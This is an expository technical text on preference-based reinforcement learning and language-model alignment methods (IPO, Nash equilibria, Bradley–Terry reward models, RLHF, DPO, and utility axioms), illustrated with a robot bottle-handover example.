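IPO learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, without having to calculate these chances. For each pair, it adjusts how strongly the policy favours the preferred response, relative to the reference, towards a fixed target. Where people disagree, the targets partly cancel out, so the result reflects how often each response wins. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which IPO avoided overfitting that affected direct preference optimisation.

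Apart from its penalty, IPO ranks policies by expected utility, as the win rule does against any fixed opponent. With P as the opponent and a weak penalty, IPO would almost always choose R, which beats P 5/9 of the time, but Q beats R. With R as the opponent, IPO would choose Q, which loses to P. An equilibrium avoids this arbitrary choice of opponent because it must not lose to any of them.

The two approaches are close in practice. IPO can draw its pairs from the learner's current policy instead of a fixed one, so that the opponent changes as the learner does. Calandriello and colleagues showed that this online version of IPO searches for an equilibrium through self-play.

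### A recent test on language models

*Direct Nash Optimization*, by Rosset and colleagues, is another equilibrium method. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues independently re-implemented its practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). In each of three rounds, the current model writes several responses and a stronger "teacher" model adds one. An annotator model rates them all, and the current model then trains on pairs with clearly different ratings, using the direct preference optimisation loss.

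In experiments from 2024, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, after adjusting for length. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4o was also both the teacher and the judge, so it may have favoured models trained on its own answers.

The gains are also weak evidence for the value of seeking an equilibrium. The annotator rates each response, and ratings cannot form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues describe the practical method as repeated direct preference optimisation, and note that the theory's guarantees don't apply to it. In separate tests, removing the teacher's responses or the pairs reused from earlier rounds lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points, so these parts explain much of the improvement.

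### Which options the mixture uses

If there are no ties between different options, a von Neumann winner uses only members of the Smith set, each of which beats every option outside the set. Suppose a mixture sometimes chose an outsider. A rival could use the same mixture but redraw until it got a member. The rival would tie on average when the first mixture chose a member and beat it when it chose an outsider, so the rival would win overall. If the first mixture used only outsiders, any member would beat it.

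Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which other payoffs guarantee this. Let Ψ(t) be the payoff when a share t of people prefer the first response. If Ψ is continuous at t = 1/2, the equilibrium always stays in the Smith set exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

A win must therefore raise the payoff by as much as the corresponding loss lowers it, and a loss must be worse than a tie. The exact sizes do not matter, so errors in a learned preference model may be harmless if the model keeps this symmetry and identifies the majority preference correctly. But Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use do not ensure that the two probabilities for a pair sum to 1. Training with these models can lead to responses outside the Smith set.

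Randomising a policy does not guarantee that it represents minority views. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium always gives that response. With any number of responses, the equilibrium always gives the one with the highest utility, provided there is only one such response and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff that depends only on pairwise preferences can always make the equilibrium match a chosen distribution of responses, such as 51% and 49%.

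The equilibrium mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if people's rankings are sufficiently random, such a response very likely doesn't exist when the number of responses is large. The chance that one of n responses beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n with three people and almost as fast as 1/n with many. The result allows some responses to be more popular than others, but only up to a limit, which a prompt with one correct answer and many poor ones may exceed.

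### Unpredictable behaviour

A robot that follows P on one run and R on the next may be harder to work with than one that always behaves the same way. The guarantee also applies only before the draw, because whichever policy the robot draws loses to one of the others.

One argument for a randomised policy is that it gives people with different tastes a share of what they want. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences over three responses form a cycle. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, and a small change in the proportions of the types changes these shares only slightly. The same change would make a reward-based learner switch from always giving one response to always giving another.

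The equilibrium is not always this stable, however. With only two responses, it also switches completely when support for one passes 50%. When three options form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If R started to beat P by more, Q's probability would rise relative to the others, because Q beats R.

The argument from differing tastes also does not apply to P, Q and R, because one expert ranks all nine handovers consistently, so there is no disagreement for a mixture to balance. The only benefit of mixing the three policies is that no other policy beats the mixture more often than it loses to it, and someone who wants a good handover may never need to compete against another policy.

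### New rivals

The answer can also change when a new policy becomes available. If P and Q are the only options, the robot always uses P, because P beats Q. Once R is added, the robot uses Q a third of the time, although P still beats Q. This cannot happen when the robot maximises expected utility, because a new option does not change the order of two existing ones.

However, a von Neumann winner has to change only when a new policy beats it or a policy it uses is removed, because it stays unbeaten after any other addition or removal. Adding an exact copy of a policy does not affect the mixture's behaviour either. A copy of Q can only share Q's probability, whereas the same copy made P the sole Copeland winner.

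The equilibrium still depends on the set of rivals, which is a problem when that set is a small sample. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proposes drawing N responses from a language model, estimating the preference between every pair, and choosing one at random according to the equilibrium for that sample. If the sample contains P and Q but not R, this method always returns P, whereas with the full set it would return each of the three a third of the time. A larger sample is less likely to omit a response like R, but the number of pairs to compare grows with N².

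## Value-based ranking by expected utility

A von Neumann winner can change when a new rival appears, because win probabilities only compare policies with one another. A value-based learner scores each policy separately. It assigns a utility u(τ) to every trajectory and defines the value of a policy as its *expected utility*:

J(π) = the sum of P(τ | π) · u(τ) over all trajectories τ.

The best policy is the one with the highest value.

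### The case for numbers

Once every trajectory has a utility, the learner can rank all policies by expected utility, which rules out cycles. P, Q and R form a cycle under the win rule, but if each handover's utility is its rank from 1 to 9, all three policies tie with an expected utility of 5. If the best handover is worth 12 instead of 9, P's expected utility rises to 6 and P ranks first.

Expected utility also accounts for how bad a disaster is. Suppose a steady robot always hands the bottle over awkwardly, while an erratic one is smooth 51% of the time and drops the bottle otherwise. Neither dominates, and the win rule favours the erratic robot however bad a drop is. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for smooth, awkward and dropped handovers, the erratic robot is barely ahead, at 2.04 to 2. If a drop is worth −2, its expected utility falls to 1.06. Expected utility can also rank robots when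 one of them carries a small risk of disaster. A robot that is smooth except for one drop in a million beats the steady robot unless a drop is worth less than about −2 million.

A learner can use an estimated utility to score new behaviour without the expert. Wirth and colleagues note this practical advantage in their 2017 survey, and add that errors in the estimated utility carry over to the policy. A relational method such as the race needs new comparisons for every new set of candidates, whereas a learner with a utility can try thousands of policies and score them all itself.

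Ranking by average utility is a further assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from axioms about choices between gambles, and an expert's ranking of single trajectories does not show whether the expert satisfies those axioms.

### Disagreement as a measure of distance

The firm grip is smooth or awkward equally often, while the light grip is smooth 80% of the time and drops the bottle otherwise. Utilities of (4, 2, 0) and (4, 2, −2) for smooth, awkward and dropped are both consistent with the expert's ranking, but the light grip has the higher expected utility under the first and the firm grip under the second. Only the ratio of the gaps between successive utilities matters, since adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The ranking doesn't determine this ratio, so a value-based learner needs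 another source for it.

The usual source is how often judges disagree. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that a judge prefers τ to τ′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(u(τ) − u(τ′)))).

Equal utilities give a preference rate of 50%, a utility gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Inverting the formula converts a preference rate p into a utility gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). The two sets of utilities then correspond to different answers about drops.

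| Prefer smooth to awkward | Prefer awkward to drop | Implied utilities | Firm grip | Light grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 88% | 98% | 4, 2, −2 | 3 | 2.8 |

The decision changes when the gap between awkward and a drop reaches 3, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 95%. Suppose 50 judges compare each of the two pairs, and 44 prefer smooth to awkward. If 47 prefer awkward to a drop, the second gap is 1.38 times the first, and the light grip ranks higher. If one more judge prefers awkward to a drop, the ratio rises to 1.60, and the firm grip ranks higher.

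If all 50 judges prefer an awkward outcome to a drop, no finite utility gap between the two fits their answers best, because a larger gap always makes unanimity more likely. Learners usually add a penalty on large utilities, which makes the gap finite, but its size then depends partly on the penalty.

A more basic difficulty is that disagreement measures how easily judges can tell two outcomes apart, which may not match how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone can see that dropping a bottle of water is worse than handing it over awkwardly. If the bottle held acid, the drop would be far worse, but agreement among the judges could hardly increase because it is already almost complete. Asking the judges to choose between a guaranteed awkward handover and a gamble between a smooth one and a drop would show how much worse the acid makes the drop.

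The logistic curve is also only one option. Wirth and colleagues list seven functions that researchers had used by 2017 to fit utilities, including one by Kupcsik and colleagues that replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. For the panel in which 44 and 48 of the 50 judges agreed, the normal curve gives a ratio of 1.49 rather than 1.60, so the light grip ranks higher instead.

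### Feature expectations

A robot may never produce exactly the same trajectory twice, so it cannot learn a separate utility for each one. Many methods describe a trajectory by a list of *features*, such as its duration or the force on the bottle, and learn a weight for each feature. Wirth and Fürnkranz set out the arithmetic, which they take from Abbeel and Ng:

1. Give each step a list of feature values, φ(s, a).
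2. Add these up along the trajectory to get μ(τ). A discount factor can make later steps count for less.
3. Multiply each total by its weight and add the results, so that u(τ) = w · μ(τ).
4. Average μ(τ) over the policy's trajectories to get its *feature expectations*, μ(π). Its expected utility is then J(π) = w · μ(π).

Suppose one feature is 1 for a smooth handover and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for a drop and 0 otherwise. The firm grip's feature expectations are (0.5, 0), and the light grip's are (0.8, 0.2). With weights of 2 and −2, the firm grip has a value of 1 and the light grip 1.2. With weights of 2 and −4, the values are 1 and 0.8. All four values are 2 lower than the earlier ones because an awkward handover now has utility 0. Once the robot has run each policy to estimate its feature expectations, it can calculate new values when the weights change without running the policies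 again.

### Learning weights from a ranking

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag applied this idea to swarm robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They wanted to avoid simulators, which are slow and inaccurate for swarms. Their expert can recognise good swarm behaviour, but can hardly demonstrate it or say what reward each robot should get.

Their robot builds its own features by grouping similar readings from its sensors and motors. It then describes a run by the fraction of time it spends in each group. Learning repeats four steps:

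1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones.
3. The learner fits weights to the ranking.
4. The robot tries out many variations of its best policy on its own. It picks the one with the highest total of estimated utility and a bonus for differing from earlier demonstrations, and demonstrates it next.

For step 3 they used a *ranking support vector machine*, which finds the weights that minimise

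½‖w‖² + C · (the sum of all ξ), subject to w · μ(better) − w · μ(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for each ranked pair.

The utility of the better run in each pair should be at least 1 higher than that of the other run. The *slack* ξ measures any shortfall, and C sets how heavily shortfalls count. Among weights that satisfy the ranking equally well, the method chooses the smallest. The required gap of 1 prevents a trivial solution. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) points out that preferences alone allow many solutions and arbitrarily small gaps.

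This method gets its gaps from the features and the required lead, not from disagreement. With the smooth and drop features above and a large C, the ranking gives weights of 1 and −1, so both gaps are 1 and the method prefers the light grip. Suppose instead that the only feature is the bottle's final height, which is 1 metre after a smooth handover, 0.8 after an awkward one and 0 after a drop. The weight must be 5 for smooth to lead awkward by 1, and awkward then leads a drop by 4. The method now prefers the firm grip, although the expert gave the same ranking.

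The gaps in utility can also depend on which runs the expert has seen. Akrour and colleagues analyse a robot that starts at the left end of a row of positions and should get as far right as possible. In this problem, the fitted utility rises by exactly 1 from each demonstrated policy to the next better one. If the demonstrations reached positions 2, 3 and 9, utility rises as much from 2 to 3 as from 3 to 9. A new demonstration that reached position 6 would double the gap between 3 and 9. For this reason, Wirth and colleagues distinguish a utility, which may shift as preferences arrive, from a fixed reward.

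Akrour and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that had to cross a maze. Between demonstrations, it tried about 70 variations and scored them all with the learned utility. It reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that asked the expert about every candidate. In a task where two robots had to explore together, the learned utility made learning about ten times faster. When the learner fitted the utility to the 121 parameters of the robot's neural network instead of features of its behaviour, it did no better than asking about every candidate, since a small change in those parameters can completely change how the robot moves. A fixed rule stood in for the expert in all these tests, so they show only that a learned utility reduces the number of questions when the answers are consistent.

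### Choosing what to show the expert

A utility can also help the robot choose informative demonstrations. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) took the higher of the proposed run's utility and the utility of the best run so far, and averaged this value over all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far.

For example, suppose the best run so far has a utility of 3 under all the weights that fit the expert's preferences. A safe new run would have a utility of 3.1 under all of them, and a risky one would have 5 under half and 0 under the other half. The risky run's average utility is 2.5, but the robot can keep the old run if the expert prefers it. The risky run therefore scores (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, compared with 3.1 for the safe run, so the robot demonstrates the risky one. Averaging over all possible weights is too slow, so the algorithm approximates the score with two support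 vector machines, one trained as if the expert preferred the new run and the other as if the expert preferred the old one.

On the mountain car and a version of the cancer-treatment simulation, this algorithm caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after 15 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning had received a complete expert demonstration at the start, while this algorithm received only one answer per run. But the simulated expert in the cancer test preferred the treatment with the smaller sum of final tumour size and toxicity. That rule weights the two equally and makes every pair of treatments comparable, so the test does not show how the method handles an expert who finds some treatments incomparable.

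Uncertainty about the weights also affects the choice of policy. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) compute a probability distribution over weights. Their formula always favors weights that satisfy one more preference over weights that widen the gaps in preferences already satisfied. Expected utility is linear in the weights, so averaging it over this distribution ranks policies the same way as using the average weights.

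If a learner considers (4, 2, 0) and (4, 2, −2) equally likely, the averages are 4, 2 and −1, and both grips have an expected utility of 3. However, the average depends on the scale of each candidate utility. Doubling the first to (8, 4, 0) leaves its own ranking unchanged, but the averages become 6, 3 and −1, and the light grip then has the higher expected utility, 4.6 compared with 4.5. Averaging utilities therefore requires a reason for putting them on the same scale.

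### Rewards for single steps

A utility for whole runs does not show which steps made a run good. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned a *Markov reward*, a number for each step that depends only on what the agent observes and does at that step. A neural network predicts the reward, and the utility of a clip is the sum of its rewards. Three processes run at the same time:

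- The agent acts and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its predicted total reward.
- The system sends pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
- The network adjusts its rewards to fit all the answers so far.

The adjustment uses the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards in one clip add up to 3 and those in the other to 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 88%. The training loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses. An answer of "equal" counts as half a preference for each clip. The system discards pairs that the person could not compare, so those answers don't affect how the reward function ranks the clips.

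With step-level rewards, the learner can use the Bellman equation, which preference-based policy iteration lacked, to improve individual actions without comparing whole runs. But it must assume that the quality of a run is a sum of these rewards.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing such clips can't determine the constant. This is harmless if all runs have the same length, but if the agent can end a run early, a positive constant encourages it to continue and a negative one to stop. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks because the agent could have learned something about the goal from them.

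They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make some mistakes even on obvious comparisons. Predicted preference rates therefore never exceed 95%. When 44 of 50 judges preferred smooth to awkward and 47 preferred awkward to a drop, the plain model gave gaps of 1.99 and 2.75, which favour the light grip. With 10% random answers, the gaps become 2.47 and 4.49. Their ratio rises from 1.38 to 1.82, which favours the firm grip. The value of each policy thus depends on how the designer explains the few judges who disagree.

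### What 700 comparisons could teach in 2017

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that received the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as artificial answers based on the true reward, except on one task, where they did better. With 1,400 artificial answers, the agent did slightly better on average than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward makes learning easier because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to success.

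Seven Atari games needed more feedback. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned substantially in most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed a standard algorithm that used the score. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot, in under an hour, to do backflips, a task for which it is hard to write a reward function.

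Asking for comparisons did not necessarily lose useful information. Christiano and colleagues got much worse results on the robotics tasks when they trained the reward network on each clip's true total reward than when they trained it on comparisons. They attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards. On Atari, neither kind of training was consistently better.

The experiments also show the danger of scoring new behaviour with an old utility. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent later reached situations they did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless rallies. New comparisons during training let people correct such errors, so a learned utility reduces the number of questions people must answer, but they still need to answer some as training continues.

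### Reward models for language

For a language model, the state is a prompt x and the response y can count as a single action. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a *reward model* r(x, y) on people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then train the language model to maximise

expected reward − β · (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy).

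The penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, π_ref, partly because the reward model is less reliable for unfamiliar responses. A larger β strengthens the penalty. The standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this training was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which repeatedly generates responses, scores them and adjusts the model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, follows from an exact solution to the problem above.

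### Deriving direct preference optimisation

For a fixed prompt, give each response the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective shows that any policy π scores

β · log Z − β · (Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It has the same form as the solution for identity preference optimisation, with a utility in place of the win probability.

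Calculating Z would require adding up over every possible response. DPO avoids this in three steps:

1. Solve the formula for the reward: r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.
2. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Z terms cancel.
3. Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model, and replace π* with the policy being trained.

With σ for the logistic function, y_w for the response that the person preferred and y_l for the other one, the loss for each comparison is

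−log σ( β · log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β · log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) ).

The policy replaces the reward model. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, β is 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

| Response | Reference | Best policy for utilities 4, 2, 0 | Best policy for utilities 4, 2, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 47% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 43% | 46% |
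| C | 30% | 10% | 4% |

We can recover the gaps from these probabilities. For each response, we divide the new probability by the old one, take the logarithm and multiply by β. With unrounded probabilities, this gives 1.71, −0.29 and −2.29 for the first policy. The gaps are 2 and 2, as in the original utilities, and for the second policy they are 2 and 4. Someone who has the policy and the reference can therefore work out how much better one response is supposed to be than another.

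Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this representation can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. DPO is therefore value-based even though it trains no separate reward model.

### How disagreement shapes the policy

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, by an amount that depends on how wrong the current policy is about the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the implicit gap is 0 and every comparison has a weight of 0.5.

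If people prefer response A to response B 88% of the time, the gap between their implicit rewards settles at 2. At that gap, each comparison that A won has a weight of 0.12 and each one that B won has a weight of 0.88, so the adjustments from A's 88% of wins and B's 12% cancel. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps pushing B's probability towards zero, however large β is. Identity preference optimisation avoids this overfitting by giving each pair a fixed target. A separate reward model has the same problem when preferences are unanimous, but developers can limit its rewards before they train the policy.

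### DPO against a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, models were trained to write positive film reviews, with an automatic classifier as the true reward. At every distance from the reference policy, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so this result compares how well they optimise it rather than the merits of different objectives.

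When the models summarised forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with each other. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. The researchers judged both value-based methods by win rate, which is a relational measure.

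By 2025, both methods were established. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, presents DPO as an alternative to training a reward model and then a policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives DPO from the same exact solution and emphasises that it is simpler to implement and more stable to train. The DPO loss is still used as a component of other methods, including the 2026 version of Direct Nash Optimization by Tsai and colleagues. The 2023 results do not show which method works better for today's much larger models.

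PPO and DPO can differ even though they share an objective. PPO generates new responses during training and scores them with the reward model, whereas DPO in its basic form learns only from pairs that people have already compared. DPO therefore loses some of the original advantage of a utility, which was that it allowed learning from behaviour no one had judged. Developers can recover part of this advantage by generating new pairs from the current policy, but a person or a model then has to compare them.

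### Inferring a policy instead of a utility

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would do. The learner starts with a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each of the expert's answers.

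To measure closeness, they compare two runs step by step and add up the differences in states and actions. Let d(τ) be the average distance between τ and the runs that the target policy would produce from the same start. The expert prefers τ to τ′ with probability

Φ( (d(τ′) − d(τ)) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ here is the amount of noise in the expert's answers. If τ is much closer to the target, this probability is near 1.

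Wirth and Fürnkranz classed the method as relational because it learns a distribution over policies without assigning any policy a utility. But −d(τ) assigns each trajectory a number, which is higher for trajectories the expert is more likely to prefer. So for any given target, the model of the expert's answers contains a utility, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The difference is in which policy the learner chooses.

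Suppose the target policy hands the bottle over on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%, and the two handovers are one unit apart. The average distance from the target is then 0.4 for a left handover and 0.6 for a right one. A learner that maximised −d would always choose the left. Wilson and colleagues' learner estimates the target policy, so with enough answers it would reproduce the 60–40 split. It can do so because the expert's answers are noisy. With σ = 1, the expert picks the left handover 58% of the time, compared with 84% if the target were always left.

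They tested the method on four control tasks with a simulated expert whose answers followed the model. On three of them, the expert compared runs of only 10 or 20 steps. The learner found a good policy on every task, even with randomly chosen questions. On the mountain car, 50 questions chosen by how much the answer should change the learner's beliefs did as well as more than 500 random ones. On the two-link swinging arm, 25 random questions were enough, which left little room for improvement.

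The method's weak point is its measure of distance between runs. Wirth and colleagues object that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks and requires a lot of knowledge about them. In the bottle task, a grip that is a few millimetres too loose may end in a drop, while an awkward handover may follow a completely different path from a smooth one. If the runs end before the bottle has fallen far, adding up differences in position would put the drop closer to the smooth handover than the awkward one is. The method would then predict that the expert prefers the drop to the awkward handover.

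## When a numerical value or a best policy exists

A value-based method estimates a utility and ranks policies by their average utility. This works only if some utility reproduces the expert's preferences between policies, and von Neumann and Morgenstern established exactly when such a utility exists. More recent work shows that a best policy can exist even when no such utility does.

### The four axioms

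The theorem concerns preferences between *gambles*, which here are probability distributions over trajectories, such as those that policies produce. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the four axioms with apples, bananas and chocolate. In the bottle task, they are as follows:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the expert prefers one or finds them equally good. An expert who finds the firm grip and the light grip incomparable violates this axiom.
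- *Transitivity*: if the firm grip is at least as good as the light grip, and the light grip is at least as good as the late grip, then the firm grip is at least as good as the late grip.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Suppose the expert prefers a smooth handover to an awkward one. If there is now a 10% chance of a drop either way, the expert should still prefer the gamble that is otherwise smooth.
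- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For some probability p, a gamble that gives a smooth handover with probability p and a drop otherwise is exactly as good as a guaranteed awkward handover.

An expert's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function on trajectories such that, of any two gambles, the one the expert prefers has the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

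The grip example shows how the axioms produce a utility. Suppose a drop has utility 0, a smooth handover has utility 1, and the break-even probability p is 0.7, so an awkward handover has utility 0.7. The firm grip is smooth half the time and awkward half the time. By independence, the expert is indifferent to replacing each awkward handover with a 70% chance of a smooth one and a 30% chance of a drop. The firm grip is therefore as good as a gamble with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of a smooth handover and a drop otherwise. The light grip offers only 0.8, so this expert prefers the firm grip. If p were 0.5, the firm grip would have utility 0.75, and the expert would prefer the light grip.

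### What a ranking of trajectories leaves open

Experts in preference-based reinforcement learning usually compare single trajectories, not gambles. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many trajectories has a compatible utility, whether or not the expert's preferences satisfy independence and continuity. But ranking policies by their average utility may not match the expert's preferences between them.

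Comparisons between single handovers cannot show whether an expert satisfies independence or continuity, however many are made. For example, an expert with a break-even probability of 0.7 and one who refuses any gamble that might end in a drop could rank the three handovers the same way.

In response to evidence that people violate the axioms, Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goal from the person's behaviour in pursuing it. This defence is less useful here because the learner has only the expert's answers, which are also behaviour.

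### A complete ranking with no best policy

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) ask what conditions preferences must satisfy for a best policy to exist. They define a *Direct Preference Process* with finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment and a preference relation on gambles over trajectories. The process has no reward, and the next observation may depend on everything that came before, just as a user's next message to a chatbot may depend on the whole conversation.

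They call a policy *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history that can arise, not only from the start. Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that such a policy exists. We restate their two-step counterexample with a robot that moves either slowly or quickly at each step. After each move, a light turns green or red with equal probability. The expert judges a gamble by its expected number of quick moves, preferring more if the run is certain to begin with a slow move and a green light, and fewer otherwise.

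Suppose the robot moves slowly first and would also move slowly after a red light. The table gives the scores for its choice after a green light.

| When the expert judges | Slow after green | Quick after green |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | −0.5 |
| After a slow move and a green light | 0 | 1 |

At the start, the light might not turn green, so the best plan is never to move quickly. Once it has turned green, moving quickly is better, so no policy is best at both times. The expert's preferences are complete and transitive because they come from a score. Even a numerical ranking of policies therefore does not guarantee an optimal policy in this sense.

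This expert is odd, but a more ordinary goal can cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. The agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Let the penalty be four times the variance. At the start, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. Always choosing 1 scores only 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. But if the first reward is 1, the agent can guarantee a total of 2 by choosing 1, so it no longer prefers its original plan.

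Both examples have a best plan at the start. A designer who can commit the robot to that plan may need nothing more. The stricter definition matters when the robot, or the person supervising it, reconsiders the plan partway through.

### Consistency under mixing

The missing condition is *consistency*. If gamble A is at least as good as gamble B, and we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportion, A's mixture must be at least as good as B's. This is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie, but not to reverse it.

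The expert with the coloured lights violates consistency. After a slow move and a green light, the expert prefers a quick second move to a slow one. But if we add to both gambles any chance of a run with a red light and two slow moves, the expert prefers the slow second move.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if preferences over the gambles possible in an environment are complete, transitive and consistent, there is an optimal policy that never randomises. One can construct it backwards:

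1. For each history before the last step, choose the action that leads to the best gamble. There is always one, because there are finitely many actions and the expert can compare them all.
2. Go back one step. Each action there leads to a mixture of possible histories. By consistency, the choices already made in those histories give the best mixture for each action, so choose the action whose mixture is best.
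3. Repeat until the first step.

The construction compares gambles without giving them numbers. If a reward expresses the preferences, the construction reduces to the Bellman equation. It also suggests when a method that improves single actions, such as preference-based policy iteration, can succeed. Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if changing a single action at any history, then following the policy, never gives a better gamble.

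However, an optimal policy may have to remember the whole history. In the earlier example, a robot approaches from the left or right and then releases the bottle on the left or right. The expert likes right–right best, then left–left, and mixtures least, so whichever side the robot approaches from, it should release the bottle on that side. A robot that doesn't remember its approach cannot do this, because the two approaches look the same to it but require different releases. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent with limited memory has an optimal policy exactly when histories that look the same to it at a given step always share an optimal action.

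### Optimal policies that no reward expresses

Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples of goals that have an optimal policy but that no reward can express, not even a reward that depends on the whole history.

In the first, some event, such as a drop, carries an unacceptable risk. A gamble with no chance of a drop scores its expected utility, where a smooth handover is worth 4 and an awkward one 2. A gamble with a positive chance q of a drop scores −e^q, so every risky gamble scores below every safe one, and a greater risk scores lower. The original formula has a constant β in place of −1. The paper requires only that β be lower than every utility, but β must also not be positive, or a greater risk would score higher.

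The firm grip scores 3. The light and late grips each drop the bottle 20% of the time, so both score −e^0.2, or about −1.22. The firm grip is therefore optimal. These preferences violate independence, because a smooth handover scores 4 and an awkward one scores 2, but adding a 10% chance of a drop to each makes both score −1.11. Mixing produces a tie but not a reversal, so consistency holds. Continuity fails too, since no mixture of smooth handovers and drops is as good as a guaranteed awkward handover.

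This rule has the unattractive consequence that the light grip ties with the late grip despite dominating it. If the firm grip were unavailable, the late grip would count as optimal.

The second example avoids this with a tie-breaking rule. The expert first compares the chances of a drop, and compares expected utilities only if those chances are equal. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the light grip now beats the late one, 3.2 to 2.4. This rule satisfies independence but not continuity. No single utility function can represent it, because the gap between awkward and a drop would have to be larger than every multiple of the gap between smooth and awkward.

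Hausner had earlier proved that if an expert satisfies every axiom except continuity, a list of utilities can represent the preferences, with each utility breaking ties in the ones before it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a case in which two numbers are enough. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of an unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If preferences among the safe gambles satisfy all four axioms, the expert compares gambles first by their probability of safety and then by the expected utility of their safe outcomes.

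Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that finite problems with such lists have an optimal policy that doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state. Their proof assumes that every item on the list gives less weight to later steps, which isn't true in the safety-first case because an accident counts equally whenever it happens. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the theorem by Colaço Carr and colleagues still guarantees an optimal policy, though it may depend on the history.

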